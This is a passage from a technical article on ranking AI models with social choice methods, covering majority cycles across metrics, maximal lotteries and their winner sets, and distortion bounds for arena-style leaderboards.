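The highest count of cycles comes from *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), which treats measures of performance as the voters. It uses HELM's results for 23 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and reports cycles in 51 of the subjects.

In formal logic, for example, three metrics rank three models as follows:

- Accuracy ranks them GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5.
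- Speed ranks them Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4.
- Shortness of output ranks them GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5.

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two metrics to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. This cycle reflects a real conflict between metrics, since the most accurate of the three models is also the slowest. But finding cycles in 51 subjects is weak evidence of how common such conflicts are. Gordienko and colleagues searched every set of three metrics out of six, and counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle under any of those sets. With 22 models, each subject had about 30,000 chances to produce a cycle.

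In the same study, Gordienko and colleagues computed the majorities in every subject for each combination of 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, 198,702 cases in all. This gives a more representative figure: the majorities were consistent with a ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same size. The share depended heavily on the choice of metrics. It was 100% with three measures of accuracy and 80.8% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

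For the winner set, the important question is whether one model beats all the others. Gordienko and colleagues counted how often this happens on HELM and on two collections of datasets for testing classifiers, PMLB and OpenML. They used three metrics on each: accuracy, speed and output length on HELM; accuracy and two kinds of robustness on PMLB; and accuracy, training time and test time on OpenML.

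| Benchmark | Cases | Majorities form a ranking | One model beats all others | No such model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 4,731 | 3,825 | 3,965 | 766 (16%) |
| PMLB | 63 | 51 | 60 | 3 (5%) |
| OpenML | 80 | 40 | 61 | 19 (24%) |

On OpenML, half the datasets have no consistent ranking, but more than half of those still have a single winner. Counting every dataset with a cycle would therefore greatly overstate how often the game has several winners.

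With three voters, an evaluator can't tell from the vote count whether a cycle is reliable. The uncertainty lies in the metrics' scores, and the evaluator can estimate it by drawing new samples of questions. When Gordienko and colleagues did this for the 3,825 HELM cases without cycles, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples on average.

*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found no cycles. Four models classified how firmly Japanese companies committed themselves in 253 answers to investors. The voters were the 45 combinations of five sets of instructions, three temperature settings (which control randomness in the output) and three metrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the other three models. This is weak evidence that cycles are rare, because four models form only four triples. Gordienko and colleagues generated random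 rankings and found no cycle in 68% of cases even with five models and three voters. The 45 voters also all used the same 253 answers, so they are far from independent.

### Do cycles become inevitable in a large field?

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of alternatives grows. Suppose at least three voters each pick one of all possible rankings of $n$ alternatives at random, with equal probability. Then

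$$P(\text{cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that depend on neither the number of alternatives nor the number of voters.

We can see where the exponential comes from by dividing the field into separate groups of three. A random ranking orders each group independently of the others, and with three voters, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. If $n$ is a multiple of three, the chance that no group forms a cycle is $(17/18)^{n/3}$. Arena's text list has 422 models, enough for 140 groups, so for a field of that size the chance is about 0.03%.

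That result concerns cycles anywhere among the alternatives, but Liu and colleagues also show that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of alternatives, $n$, grows. With three voters, the probability that one exists falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and with a large fixed number of voters it falls nearly as fast as $1/n$. If the paper's assumptions held for AI systems, large arenas would almost always have several winners.

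Liu and colleagues extend both results to systems of unequal quality, because assuming that all rankings are equally likely treats every system as equally good. That assumption is false for a list that includes both the newest models and ones several years old. In the extension, each system has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. A voter picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. Cycles still become almost certain as the number of systems grows, provided that all weights stay between two fixed limits. The constants now depend on those limits and on the number of voters.

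The dependence on the number of voters is crucial. In this model, the chance that a voter puts *i* above *j* is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. If the weights differ and enough people vote, every majority will prefer the alternative with the larger weight, so there will be no cycles. For example, if the better of two systems wins 55% of votes on average, it has the majority 57% of the time with three voters and 99.9% of the time with 1,001. The cycles in the theorem come from adding alternatives while the number of voters stays fixed. That fits the problem Liu and colleagues study, in which a few people rank many possible answers to one prompt, but the theorem does not show that a large population of voters has circular preferences among AI systems.

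The theorem is still a useful warning about crowded leaderboards. In November 2026, Arena's top two text models were so evenly matched that it would take at least 9,600 votes between them to establish which one the majority prefers. An even spread of votes across pairs would provide only about a hundred. The raw counts are therefore likely to show cycles among closely matched leaders whether or not users' majority preferences contain them.

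Cycles become more common as more models are compared, but the increase is much slower in real data than in random rankings. In the HELM data with three metrics, Gordienko and colleagues found no majority cycles in 98% of cases with three models, 94% with five and 80% with nine. For random rankings, the figures were 94%, 68% and 14%.

Differences in quality help explain the gap. When an odd number of voters rank three systems without ties, the systems can't form a cycle if one of them is good enough that nobody ranks it last. This follows from a theorem Duncan Black published in 1948. Lasting cycles need sizeable groups of voters with opposed tastes, as in the four-system example, or conflicting metrics, such as accuracy and speed.

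### When the test finds a single winner

Gharat and colleagues found a Condorcet winner in the pooled human votes for all seven sets they examined. When there is a Condorcet winner, the method returns only that system, and the result differs from a score ranking only if the scores put another system first.

This can happen in principle, as it does to Z in the five-voter example. A Condorcet winner is most at risk when it beats everyone narrowly while a rival beats weak systems by large margins. If every pair has the same number of votes, the Condorcet winner can't come last, because it wins more than half its votes against every opponent and so its total is above average.

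The real votes contain no clear case of a Condorcet winner that fails to rank first by score. In Arena's image votes, model A has an average win rate of 66% and the next best model has 54%, so A would also lead a Bradley-Terry ranking based on equal numbers of votes. In TigerLab's image votes, Gharat and colleagues found that the winner of every pair also has the higher average win rate, so the Condorcet winner has the highest average. In Chang and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first under Bradley-Terry. Scores and majorities do disagree about some lower-ranked models. In Arena's text votes, DeepSeek R1 beats DeepSeek V3 but doesn't have the higher average win rate, though neither is the Condorcet winner.

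Solving the game on pooled human votes will therefore often add nothing to the choice of a winner. Checking that the highest-scoring system beats every other is still worthwhile, because it requires only one row of the matrix. The game is more likely to be useful when the voters are metrics with opposed aims. There was no single winner in 16% of the HELM cases when the voters were accuracy, speed and output length, or in 24% of the OpenML datasets when they were accuracy and two measures of computing time.

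## Solving the game and reading off the winners

If no system beats all the others, the evaluator has to find a maximal lottery, a mixture of systems that no opponent beats on average. A standard optimisation program does this, and with only three or four systems the evaluator can do it by hand.

### The linear program

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the lottery gives to system *i*. Its average payoff against an opponent *j* is the sum of $p_i M_{ij}$ over all *i*. The best lottery is the one whose worst average is as high as possible:

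$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i M_{ij} \geq v \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1, \qquad p_i \geq 0$$

Here $v$ is the payoff that the lottery guarantees. The objective and the constraints contain no squares or products of the unknowns, so this is a linear program. The constraints only need to cover single systems as opponents, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against its members and can't be lower than the lowest of them.

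The highest possible $v$ is always exactly zero. It can't be positive, since an opponent can copy the lottery. It can't be negative either, because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In a zero-sum game, the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold them. Write $p^\top M q$ for the average payoff of lottery $p$ against lottery $q$. Swapping the lotteries reverses its sign, so

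$$v = \max_p \min_q \, p^\top M q = \min_q \max_p \, p^\top M q = -\max_q \min_p \, q^\top M p = -v$$

and only zero equals its own negative. The evaluator can therefore set $v$ to zero and look for any lottery without a negative payoff. If a solver reports a best value clearly different from zero, the matrix probably contains an error, such as a margin with the wrong sign.

A list of 422 models, like Arena's, needs only 422 payoff constraints. Much larger games are harder to solve. For example, the payoff matrix for the 52,958 Diplomacy players that Lanctot and colleagues studied would have about 2.8 billion entries.

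### The four-system example

B does at least as well as D against every opponent, so moving probability from D to B never lowers a payoff, and we can start by leaving D out. The other three form a cycle, and the lottery must include all of them. Any one alone loses to another, and in any pair one beats the other, so a player would do better to drop the loser.

Against each of its own members, the lottery must break even exactly. Its payoff against itself is zero, and that zero is an average of its payoffs against its members. None of these is negative, so all of them must be zero. Writing $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three probabilities, this gives three equations:

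- Against A, the gain from C equals the loss from B: $0.2c = 0.3b$.
- Against B, the gain from A equals the loss from C: $0.3a = 0.5c$.
- Against C, the gain from B equals the loss from A: $0.5b = 0.2a$.

The last two equations give $c = 0.6a$ and $b = 0.4a$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, $a$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 0.3. We check this lottery against all four opponents in the table.

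| Opponent | From A (50%) | From B (20%) | From C (30%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | -0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0 | -0.15 | 0 |
| C | -0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.20 | -0.15 | 0.20 |

The lottery ties with A, B and C and beats D by a margin of 0.20, which is a win rate of 60%. The winners are A, B and C.

C is among the winners and D is not, even though D beats C 75–25. C is the only system that beats A, which keeps A from being the sole winner. D can't do the same because it loses to A, by the same margin as B does.

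### What the weights mean

The solution for any three-way cycle has the same form. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then

$$p_A = \frac{M_{BC}}{M_{AB} + M_{BC} + M_{CA}}$$

and the formulas for B and C follow the same pattern. Each system's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. A has half the weight because B beats C by 0.50, a result in which A plays no part.

The weights therefore don't measure quality. C has a larger weight than B, even though B wins 70% of its votes and C wins 37%. The next table changes one result at a time and keeps the others fixed. D stays out of the support in every row.

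| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| B beats C 95–5 instead of 75–25 | 64% | 14% | 21% |
| A beats B 75–25 instead of 65–35 | 42% | 17% | 42% |
| C beats A 70–30 instead of 60–40 | 42% | 33% | 25% |

In each case both systems in the changed pair lose weight, and the third system gains it. When B beats C by more, B's weight falls from 20% to 14%. This happens because the lottery must break even against B, where it gains from A and loses from C. If C loses to B more heavily, the lottery must contain more of A for every share of C. A developer who improves a system can therefore see its weight fall, so publishing the weights as a league table would mislead readers.

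The weights describe a stable mixture. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) gives a parallel from biology. The moves are species, and the payoffs reflect how often an individual of one species beats one of another. The weights are then the species' shares of a stable population, and the support is the set of species that survive. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* suggests that the probabilities can also represent shares of time or money. If a company randomly sent 50% of its prompts to A, 20% to B and 30% to C, voters like the 100 in the example would prefer its answers to those of any fixed rival at least half the time.

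### Ties and multiple solutions

Exact ties, or gaps in the matrix filled with zeros, can produce more than one maximal lottery, and the winner set can then depend on which one is used. Suppose there are three systems, where X ties with both Y and Z, and Y beats Z 60–40. Always picking X is a maximal lottery, because X never loses. Always picking Y is another, and so is any mixture of X and Y. No maximal lottery includes Z, because any lottery that does would lose to Y on average.

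The winner set combines the supports of all maximal lotteries, so here it contains X and Y. A single lottery isn't enough because its support could be X alone, Y alone or both, depending on the software. Including only the systems that appear in every maximal lottery would leave the set empty here.

This combined set is also the support of a single maximal lottery. The average of two maximal lotteries is also maximal, because its payoff against each opponent is the average of two nonnegative payoffs. It includes every system that either lottery includes, so averaging enough maximal lotteries gives one that contains every winner.

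Exact ties become rare as votes accumulate, and a parity check can sometimes rule out multiple solutions. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton proved in 1997, according to Brandl, that there is only one optimal lottery if every payoff between two different systems is an odd whole number. This condition holds when an odd number of voters each rank all the systems without ties, because the difference in votes between any two systems is then odd.

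The result also applies to an arena where some pairs have more votes than others. Multiplying the matrix by the product of all the vote counts turns each entry into the pair's lead times the vote counts of the other pairs, and doesn't change the optimal lotteries. If every pair has an odd number of votes, not counting ties, these entries are odd and the solution is unique. Adding one imaginary vote to each side, as Khalaf and colleagues do, keeps the counts odd. A pair that never met has zero votes, which is an even number, so a unique solution isn't guaranteed when the matrix includes such a pair.

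Brandl shows that a game with several optimal lotteries must contain an even-sized group of systems whose payoff matrix has a determinant of zero. If all the payoffs off the diagonal are odd, the determinant for any even-sized group is odd, so it can't be zero and the game has only one optimal lottery.

Brandl also proves that a unique maximal lottery always has an odd number of winners. It can't have two, for example, because if one beats the other, the loser drops out, and if they tie, the lottery isn't unique. An even number of winners is therefore a sign of ties or of a numerical problem. Lanctot and colleagues report such a case from AgentBench, a benchmark that tests language models on eight tasks. After they set aside six stronger models, the lottery gave a probability of 0.56 to chatglm and 0.43 to t-bison-001. If the missing 0.01 is only rounding, the two models tied, and other lotteries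 would have been just as good. Chatglm's lead of 0.13 would then not be evidence that it is the better model.

### How many winners to expect

The number of winners depends on how much the results resemble chance. Brandl's main theorem concerns random games in which no system has an advantage, such as when each margin is an independent draw from a distribution centred on zero. In such a game with $n$ systems, each group with an odd number of members has probability $2^{-(n-1)}$ of being the support. With three systems, each has a 25% chance of winning alone, and there is a 25% chance that all three win. With 23 systems, the average number of winners is 11.5, and the chance of a single winner is about 1 in 180,000.

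Winner sets based on voters' preferences are usually much smaller. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites simulations by Brandt and Seedig (2014) in which winner sets averaged fewer than four members for up to 30 alternatives, under several assumptions about how voters' preferences arise. Khalaf and colleagues found one winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the pooled votes for 23 Arena models. A winner set that includes half the field is therefore a reason to suspect that the votes are mostly noise.

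### When is a system out?

We can use one maximal lottery to rule out systems as members of every other. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are both maximal. Neither loses to the other on average, so their payoff against each other is zero. This payoff is an average of $p$'s payoffs against the members of $q$, and none of these is negative, so all of them are zero. A system that $p$ beats by any amount therefore can't be a member of $q$. This is an instance of complementary slackness in linear programming.

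Conversely, if no maximal lottery beats a system, at least one maximal lottery includes it. Brandl credits this result, the equalizer theorem, to Raghavan (1994). Together, the two results show that a system is a winner exactly when no maximal lottery beats it.

The test gives three possible readings for each system in a solver's output:

- The lottery gives it a positive weight. It is a winner.
- It has zero weight and the lottery beats it. It is out.
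- It has zero weight and the lottery only ties with it. There are other maximal lotteries, and the evaluator has to look at them before deciding.

In the four-system example, the payoff against D is 0.20, so D belongs to no maximal lottery. The equations for A, B and C have only one solution, so the maximal lottery is unique even though each pair has an even number of votes. In the example with X, Y and Z, a solver might return X alone. Since X ties with both Y and Z, this result doesn't show whether either of them is also a winner. Always picking Y is also maximal, so Y is a winner, and Z is not because Y beats it.

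### Getting every winner from a solver

Many solvers use the simplex method, which returns a corner of the set of optimal solutions. In the X, Y and Z example, the corners are X alone and Y alone, so the output always leaves out one of the two winners. Interior-point solvers usually reach the middle of the set, but some then move to a corner as a last step. An evaluator who reads the winners off a single run may therefore publish an incomplete list without any warning from the software.

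Brandt and Fischer, in *On the Hardness and Existence of Quasi-Strict Equilibria* (2008), give a second linear program that finds all the winners at once. In the notation used here, it is

$$\text{maximise } \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i M_{ij} \geq 0 \quad \text{and} \quad p_j + \sum_i p_i M_{ij} \geq \varepsilon \text{ for every } j$$

with probabilities that are not negative and add up to 1, as before. The first constraint makes the lottery maximal. The second adds each system's weight to the lottery's payoff against it. If the sum is positive, the system either has some weight or loses to the lottery, which removes the third, undecided reading. Brandt and Fischer prove that a solution with a positive $\varepsilon$ always exists, so the support of the resulting lottery is the full winner set.

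For the four systems, this program returns the same lottery as before, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.20. For X, Y and Z, it gives X a weight of 1/6 and Y a weight of 5/6, and this mixture beats Z by 1/6. The split between X and Y is a by-product of the program. Nash averaging takes the equilibrium with the highest entropy (the most even one) and would give X and Y a weight of 1/2 each, but both methods find the same winners. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* instead adds a penalty term to the game so that only one equilibrium exists.

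Rounding causes a different problem. Solvers work with limited precision and may return a weight of 0.0000001 where the exact answer is zero, so evaluators need a cut-off below which they treat a weight as zero. Even a cut-off of 0.001 can remove a real winner. Suppose A beats B by only 5,001 votes to 4,999, while B still beats C by 0.50 and C still beats A by 0.20. C's weight is proportional to the margin between A and B, so it falls to about 0.0003. The cut-off then leaves only A and B as winners, although C beats A 60–40. Evaluators can detect this error because the number of winners is even.

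Votes are whole numbers, so the evaluator can avoid the threshold by solving the program in exact fractions. If that is too slow, the evaluator can check the payoffs as well as the weights. D has zero weight and a payoff of 0.20, so no reasonable threshold could make it a winner. A system whose weight and payoff are both close to zero needs a closer look.

### Where the idea came from

Kreweras's 1965 lotteries used only the sign of each majority. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Fishburn's 1984 version allowed any odd function of the margins, meaning any function that gives opposite payoffs for opposite margins. Signs, margins and log-odds can therefore all serve as payoffs.

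In 1993, Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton shifted attention from the lottery to its support by introducing the bipartisan set, which also used only signs. They assumed that no pair is tied, which makes the equilibrium unique. *Computing the Minimal Covering Set* (Brandt and Fischer, 2008) describes how Dutta and Laslier extended the idea to ties in 1999 by including every alternative that some equilibrium uses. Dutta and Laslier called the result the essential set.

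The name "bipartisan set" can therefore be confusing. Khalaf and colleagues use it for the game with margins, where the winners can differ, as they did when D lost only narrowly to A and B.

The computer scientists Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen reached the same lotteries in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory* (2010) while trying to define when one voting system is better than another. They noted that their "GT method" is the margin-based case of Fishburn's lotteries. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) lists their paper among the many that rediscovered or studied Fishburn's proposal.

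*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) brought the idea into machine learning. Dudík and colleagues studied programs that learn which action to take from comparisons between pairs of actions. Earlier work had typically assumed that a Condorcet winner exists, which they considered often unrealistic. They replaced the Condorcet winner with a randomised policy that beats or ties with every other policy, which they named the von Neumann winner.

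## What membership in the winner set guarantees

A maximal lottery wins at least half the votes, on average, against any rival. If a system drawn from lottery *p* meets a system drawn from lottery *q*, the average win rate is

$$W(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\, p^\top M q$$

and the last term can't be negative when *p* is maximal. The rival can be a single system or a mixture. The average covers both the draw and the choice of voter, and it assumes that new voters and prompts resemble those behind the payoff matrix. The rival must also commit before seeing the draw. In the four-system example, an opponent who knew that the draw had produced C could reply with B and win 75% of the votes.

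### The lottery and its members

The guarantee of at least 50% of the votes against every rival applies to the lottery as a whole, not to each system in it. Alone, A wins only 40% against C, B wins 35% against A, and C wins 25% against B or D. A single system could meet the guarantee only if it were a Condorcet winner, which beats every rival, or if it tied with some rivals and lost to none. If there is no such system, only a mixture can meet it.

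Individual winners have a weaker property. Each ties exactly with the lottery, as A, B and C do in the example, so it must either tie with all the other winners or beat at least one of them.

Beating one other winner narrowly can be enough. Suppose 1,000 users compare three systems, F, G and H:

- 495 users rank them F, G, H.
- 495 users rank them G, H, F.
- 10 users rank them H, F, G.

A system can be in the winner set even when almost all users prefer another system to it. Suppose that, among 1,000 users, F beats G 505–495, G beats H 990–10, and H beats F 505–495. The maximal lottery gives F 98%, G 1% and H 1%, so all three are winners. H is in the set because it is the only system that beats F, even though 99% of users prefer G to H and only ten rank H first. A company that adopted H because it was a winner would disappoint nearly everyone who had tried G.

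### Which systems are always in or out

A dominated system cannot be in the winner set. X dominates Y if X beats Y and does at least as well as Y against every other system. If a maximal lottery included Y, Y would tie with that lottery on average. X would do better than Y against the lottery, because X beats Y, while Y only ties with itself, and X does no worse than Y against the other members. X would therefore beat the lottery on average, which no system can do to a maximal lottery. In the four-system example, B dominates D.

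If every voter ranks X above Y, then Y can't be a winner. Any voter who ranks Y above a third system also ranks X above it, so X dominates Y. This argument holds only if the same voters judge every pair. In an arena, where different people vote on different pairs, a 100–0 win over Y does not show that X does better than Y against the other systems.

The method is Condorcet consistent, meaning that a Condorcet winner is always the only winner. If X beats every other system, always picking X has a positive average payoff against any lottery that sometimes picks something else. No such lottery is maximal, so X is the only winner. Conversely, if X is the only winner, it beats every other system, because any system that tied with X would also be a winner. The only member of a winner set is therefore guaranteed at least half the votes against any rival.

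### Combining groups of voters

Maximal lotteries also satisfy population consistency, which means that if the same lottery is maximal for two separate groups of voters, it is maximal for the combined group. This follows from the averaging argument in the example of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking voters. If the votes on every pair of systems come from the same mix of the two groups, a lottery that doesn't lose to any rival in either group can't lose to one in the pooled votes.

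H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule that names winners without giving them probabilities can have both consistency properties. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) presents a proof that needs only nine voters and three candidates, here called P, Q and R.

| Voters | Rankings | Majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 2 × P, Q, R; 2 × Q, R, P; 2 × R, P, Q | P beats Q 4–2, Q beats R 4–2, R beats P 4–2 |
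| Three | 2 × P, R, Q; 1 × R, P, Q | P beats R 2–1, P beats Q 3–0, R beats Q 3–0 |
| All nine | | R beats P 5–4, R beats Q 5–4, P beats Q 7–2 |

The rule must select at least one winner for the six voters. Suppose it selects P; if it selects Q or R instead, we can relabel the candidates in the group of three to match. P is the Condorcet winner among the three voters, so the rule selects P there too. Population consistency then requires P to be a winner among all nine voters, but R is now the Condorcet winner and must be the only winner.

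Brandt and colleagues also studied a stricter version of population consistency, in which the combined winners must be exactly the candidates who won in both groups. They found by computer search that the conflict then arises with eight voters but not with seven.

The maximal lottery avoids the contradiction because the two groups have no lottery in common. The six voters' lottery gives each candidate a third, and the three voters' lottery gives everything to P. The winner set alone does not avoid it, because P belongs to the winner set of each group but not to that of all nine voters. So an evaluator who finds that a model is a winner among English-speaking users and among Spanish-speaking users can't conclude that it is a winner among all of them. The conclusion does follow if the two groups share a maximal lottery that includes the model, or if the model beats every rival in both groups.

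### Why this lottery and no other

The main theorem of *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* is that maximal lotteries are the only method with both population consistency and composition consistency, a condition on how a method treats clones. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Every voter ranks all the alternatives without ties, and only the share of voters with each ranking matters.
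- Small changes in those shares don't cause the method to jump to an unrelated lottery.
- If two lotteries are acceptable, so is any mixture of them.
- The method nearly always returns a single lottery.
- With one voter and two alternatives, the voter's favourite wins.
- There is no limit on how many alternatives could exist.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* proves a version for finite numbers of voters. It also shows that the last assumption matters, because some other method also meets both conditions when the number of possible alternatives is fixed at five or more.

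Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and follows their first choice, is population-consistent but not composition-consistent. In the four-system example, it would give A 40%, B 35% and C 25%. Solving the game with the cube of each margin as the payoff is composition-consistent but not population-consistent. An evaluator who accepts both conditions therefore has a reason to use plain margins as payoffs rather than another function of them.

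The theorem supports a leaderboard less strongly than an election, because Arena voters typically compare two answers to their own prompt and never rank all the systems. The theorem also characterizes the lottery rather than the winner set, which lacks population consistency on its own.

### Narrow losses and heavy losses

Suppose X beats Y 501–499 and both beat eight other systems 90–10. X is the only winner. If one voter switches from X to Y, they tie and both are winners. If a second switches, Y is the only winner. Y's exclusion in the original vote is therefore almost no evidence about its quality, while H is a winner despite losing 990–10.

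Exploitability, the largest average margin by which an opponent can beat a given choice, shows the difference. For a single system, it is the margin of its worst defeat. Always picking Y has an exploitability of 0.002, compared with 0.98 for H. In the four-system example, the figures are 0.20 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.50 for C and 1.00 for D. An evaluator who wants to show which systems are nearly unbeatable should publish these figures beside the winner set, since membership doesn't reveal them.

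### How much satisfaction the method can lose

A vote records which system someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose 60 users rate X at 0.6 and Y at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while 40 users rate X at 0 and Y at 1. If everyone votes for the system they rate higher, X wins 60–40 and is the only winner, even though its average rating is 0.36 and Y's is 0.70. If the 60 users rated X at 0.01 and Y at 0, the votes would be the same, but the averages would be 0.006 and 0.40.

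Researchers measure this loss by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any choice could give to the average satisfaction the method's choice gives. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the satisfaction they could have had. When votes always follow ratings, as in the example, the distortion of maximal lotteries has no upper limit.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtained a finite limit by assuming that people vote less reliably when they care less. Each user has their own ratings $u$, between 0 and 1, and prefers *x* to *y* with probability

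$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably votes follow ratings and is the same for everyone. Suppose it is 4.6, so that a user picks a system rated 0 over one rated 1 only 1% of the time. In the first example, each of the 60 users who slightly prefer X votes for it about 61% of the time, while each of the 40 who strongly prefer Y votes for Y 99% of the time. On average, Y wins about 63% of the votes, so the size of the majority now partly reflects how strongly users feel.

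The bound follows from the guarantee of half the votes. The curve $\sigma$ is steepest when the two ratings are equal and flattens as they move apart. Let $L = 1/4$ be its slope at zero and $\ell = (\sigma(\beta) - 1/2)/\beta$ its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. If $U$ is the average rating over all users, Gölz and colleagues show that

$$W(p, q) - \frac{1}{2} \leq \beta\,\big(L\,U(p) - \ell\,U(q)\big)$$

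Let *q* be the system with the highest average rating. Since *p* wins at least half the votes against it, the left side is at least zero, and therefore

$$\frac{U(q)}{U(p)} \leq \frac{L}{\ell} = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

This bound is for the lottery, but applying the inequality again bounds each winner's distortion. Every winner ties with the lottery, so its average rating is at least $\ell/L$ times the lottery's. Each winner's distortion is therefore at most the square of the lottery's bound.

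| β | Chance of choosing a system rated 0 over one rated 1 | Bound for the lottery | Bound for any one winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

These figures assume enough votes to know the true win rates. They are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

Gölz and colleagues also prove that if each user casts only one vote, no method can guarantee less distortion than the lottery for every number of systems. In their construction, a small minority rates one system at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority rates that system at 0 and all the others just above 0. The sizes of the two groups are chosen so that the votes on every pair of systems split evenly. The votes therefore don't identify the minority's favorite, even though its average rating is $L/\ell$ times as high as any other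 system's. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes research showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population. Collecting more votes per person may therefore help more than changing the rule.

Bradley-Terry scores have a worse guarantee than the lottery. For large values of $\beta$, the distortion of the system with the highest score can be at least about $\beta$, twice the lottery's bound. If the two systems in each comparison are drawn independently, that system's distortion is at most the square of the lottery's bound. The same upper bound applies to an arbitrary member of the winner set, so the case for the game is much stronger if an evaluator uses the whole lottery than if they pick any winner.

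Gölz and colleagues show that under some ways of choosing which pairs of systems an arena compares, the distortion of the top Bradley-Terry system has no upper limit, while the lottery's bound still holds. They consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, which shows new and leading models more often. Reweighting the votes to imitate even sampling of pairs, as Chiang and colleagues do, should reduce the problem.

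An evaluator who needs a single system can also use the Copeland rule, which picks the system that beats the most opponents. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) shows that, in a similar model where voters rank all the candidates, the Copeland rule's distortion is at most twice the lottery's bound. At a $\beta$ of 4.6 this gives a bound of 4.69, which is somewhat better than the bound for an arbitrary winner.

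All these limits depend on users voting less reliably when they care less. If users vote consistently on trivial differences, such as a slightly neater layout, $\beta$ is high and the guarantee is weak. The averages also cover all users, and Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that they guarantee nothing to any one group.

#### Distortion when preferences depend on distance

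Another line of research drops the assumption about voting errors and places voters and candidates in a common space. Voters prefer the closer candidate, and a candidate is worse the greater its average distance from the voters. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) proves that a maximal lottery's average distance is at most three times the smallest possible, and cites earlier research showing that no rule using only pairwise vote shares can guarantee less. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) prove a limit of 8.124 times for any single winner. Rules that use more than pairwise shares can improve on the limit of three. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026) reaches 2.5 by combining a maximal lottery with a rule based on vetoes.

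The assumption of a common space is doubtful for AI systems. As Gölz and colleagues note, it implies that if one user is very happy with two systems and a second user is very happy with one of them, the second user must also like the other. But a programmer and a novelist could easily both like one model while only the programmer likes another that writes good code and dull prose.

### Is a lottery an answer?

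A lottery may seem a strange answer to someone who asks which system is best. The guarantee also holds only before the draw. In the four-system example, whichever system is drawn, a majority would have preferred another. A company about to sign a one-year contract with a single supplier will draw only once, so a guarantee about the average over possible draws is of little use to it.

The objection is much weaker when the choice is repeated. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* argues that lotteries are easier to accept when people use them often, because the results then average out. A service that uses the weights to divide thousands of prompts a day will, over time, come close to the lottery's expected win rate. The method also gives one system all the traffic whenever there is a Condorcet winner, as there was in all seven sets of human votes that Gharat and colleagues checked.

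For people who dislike complicated probabilities, Cai and colleagues suggest publishing a short list of systems, with repeats allowed, and picking an entry uniformly at random. In the four-system example, a ten-entry list with A five times, B twice and C three times reproduces the lottery exactly. A list of roughly 40 entries is enough to keep every rival's win rate below about 60%, however many systems and voters there are.

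An evaluator can also publish only the set, without the weights. This avoids the objection to randomness and suits a report that has to describe the votes without making a decision for the reader. But the guarantee of half the votes applies to the weighted mixture, so it is lost without the weights. Readers still learn that no listed system is dominated and that each ties with the best mixture. If there are several winners, though, none is guaranteed to be a safe choice on its own.

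## Checking the winner set when systems are added or removed

The set of models in an arena keeps changing as companies release new ones and old ones disappear. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that 205 of the 243 public models on Chatbot Arena had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, with no announcement. A winner set doesn't change when a losing system leaves, and it would be of little use if it did. But it can change a great deal when a winner leaves or a strong newcomer arrives.

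### Removing a system

Removing a system *z* that is not a winner leaves the winner set unchanged. No maximal lottery of the full game includes *z*, so all of them are still available without it. Each still has an average payoff of at least zero against every remaining system, so it is still maximal, and every old winner remains a winner.

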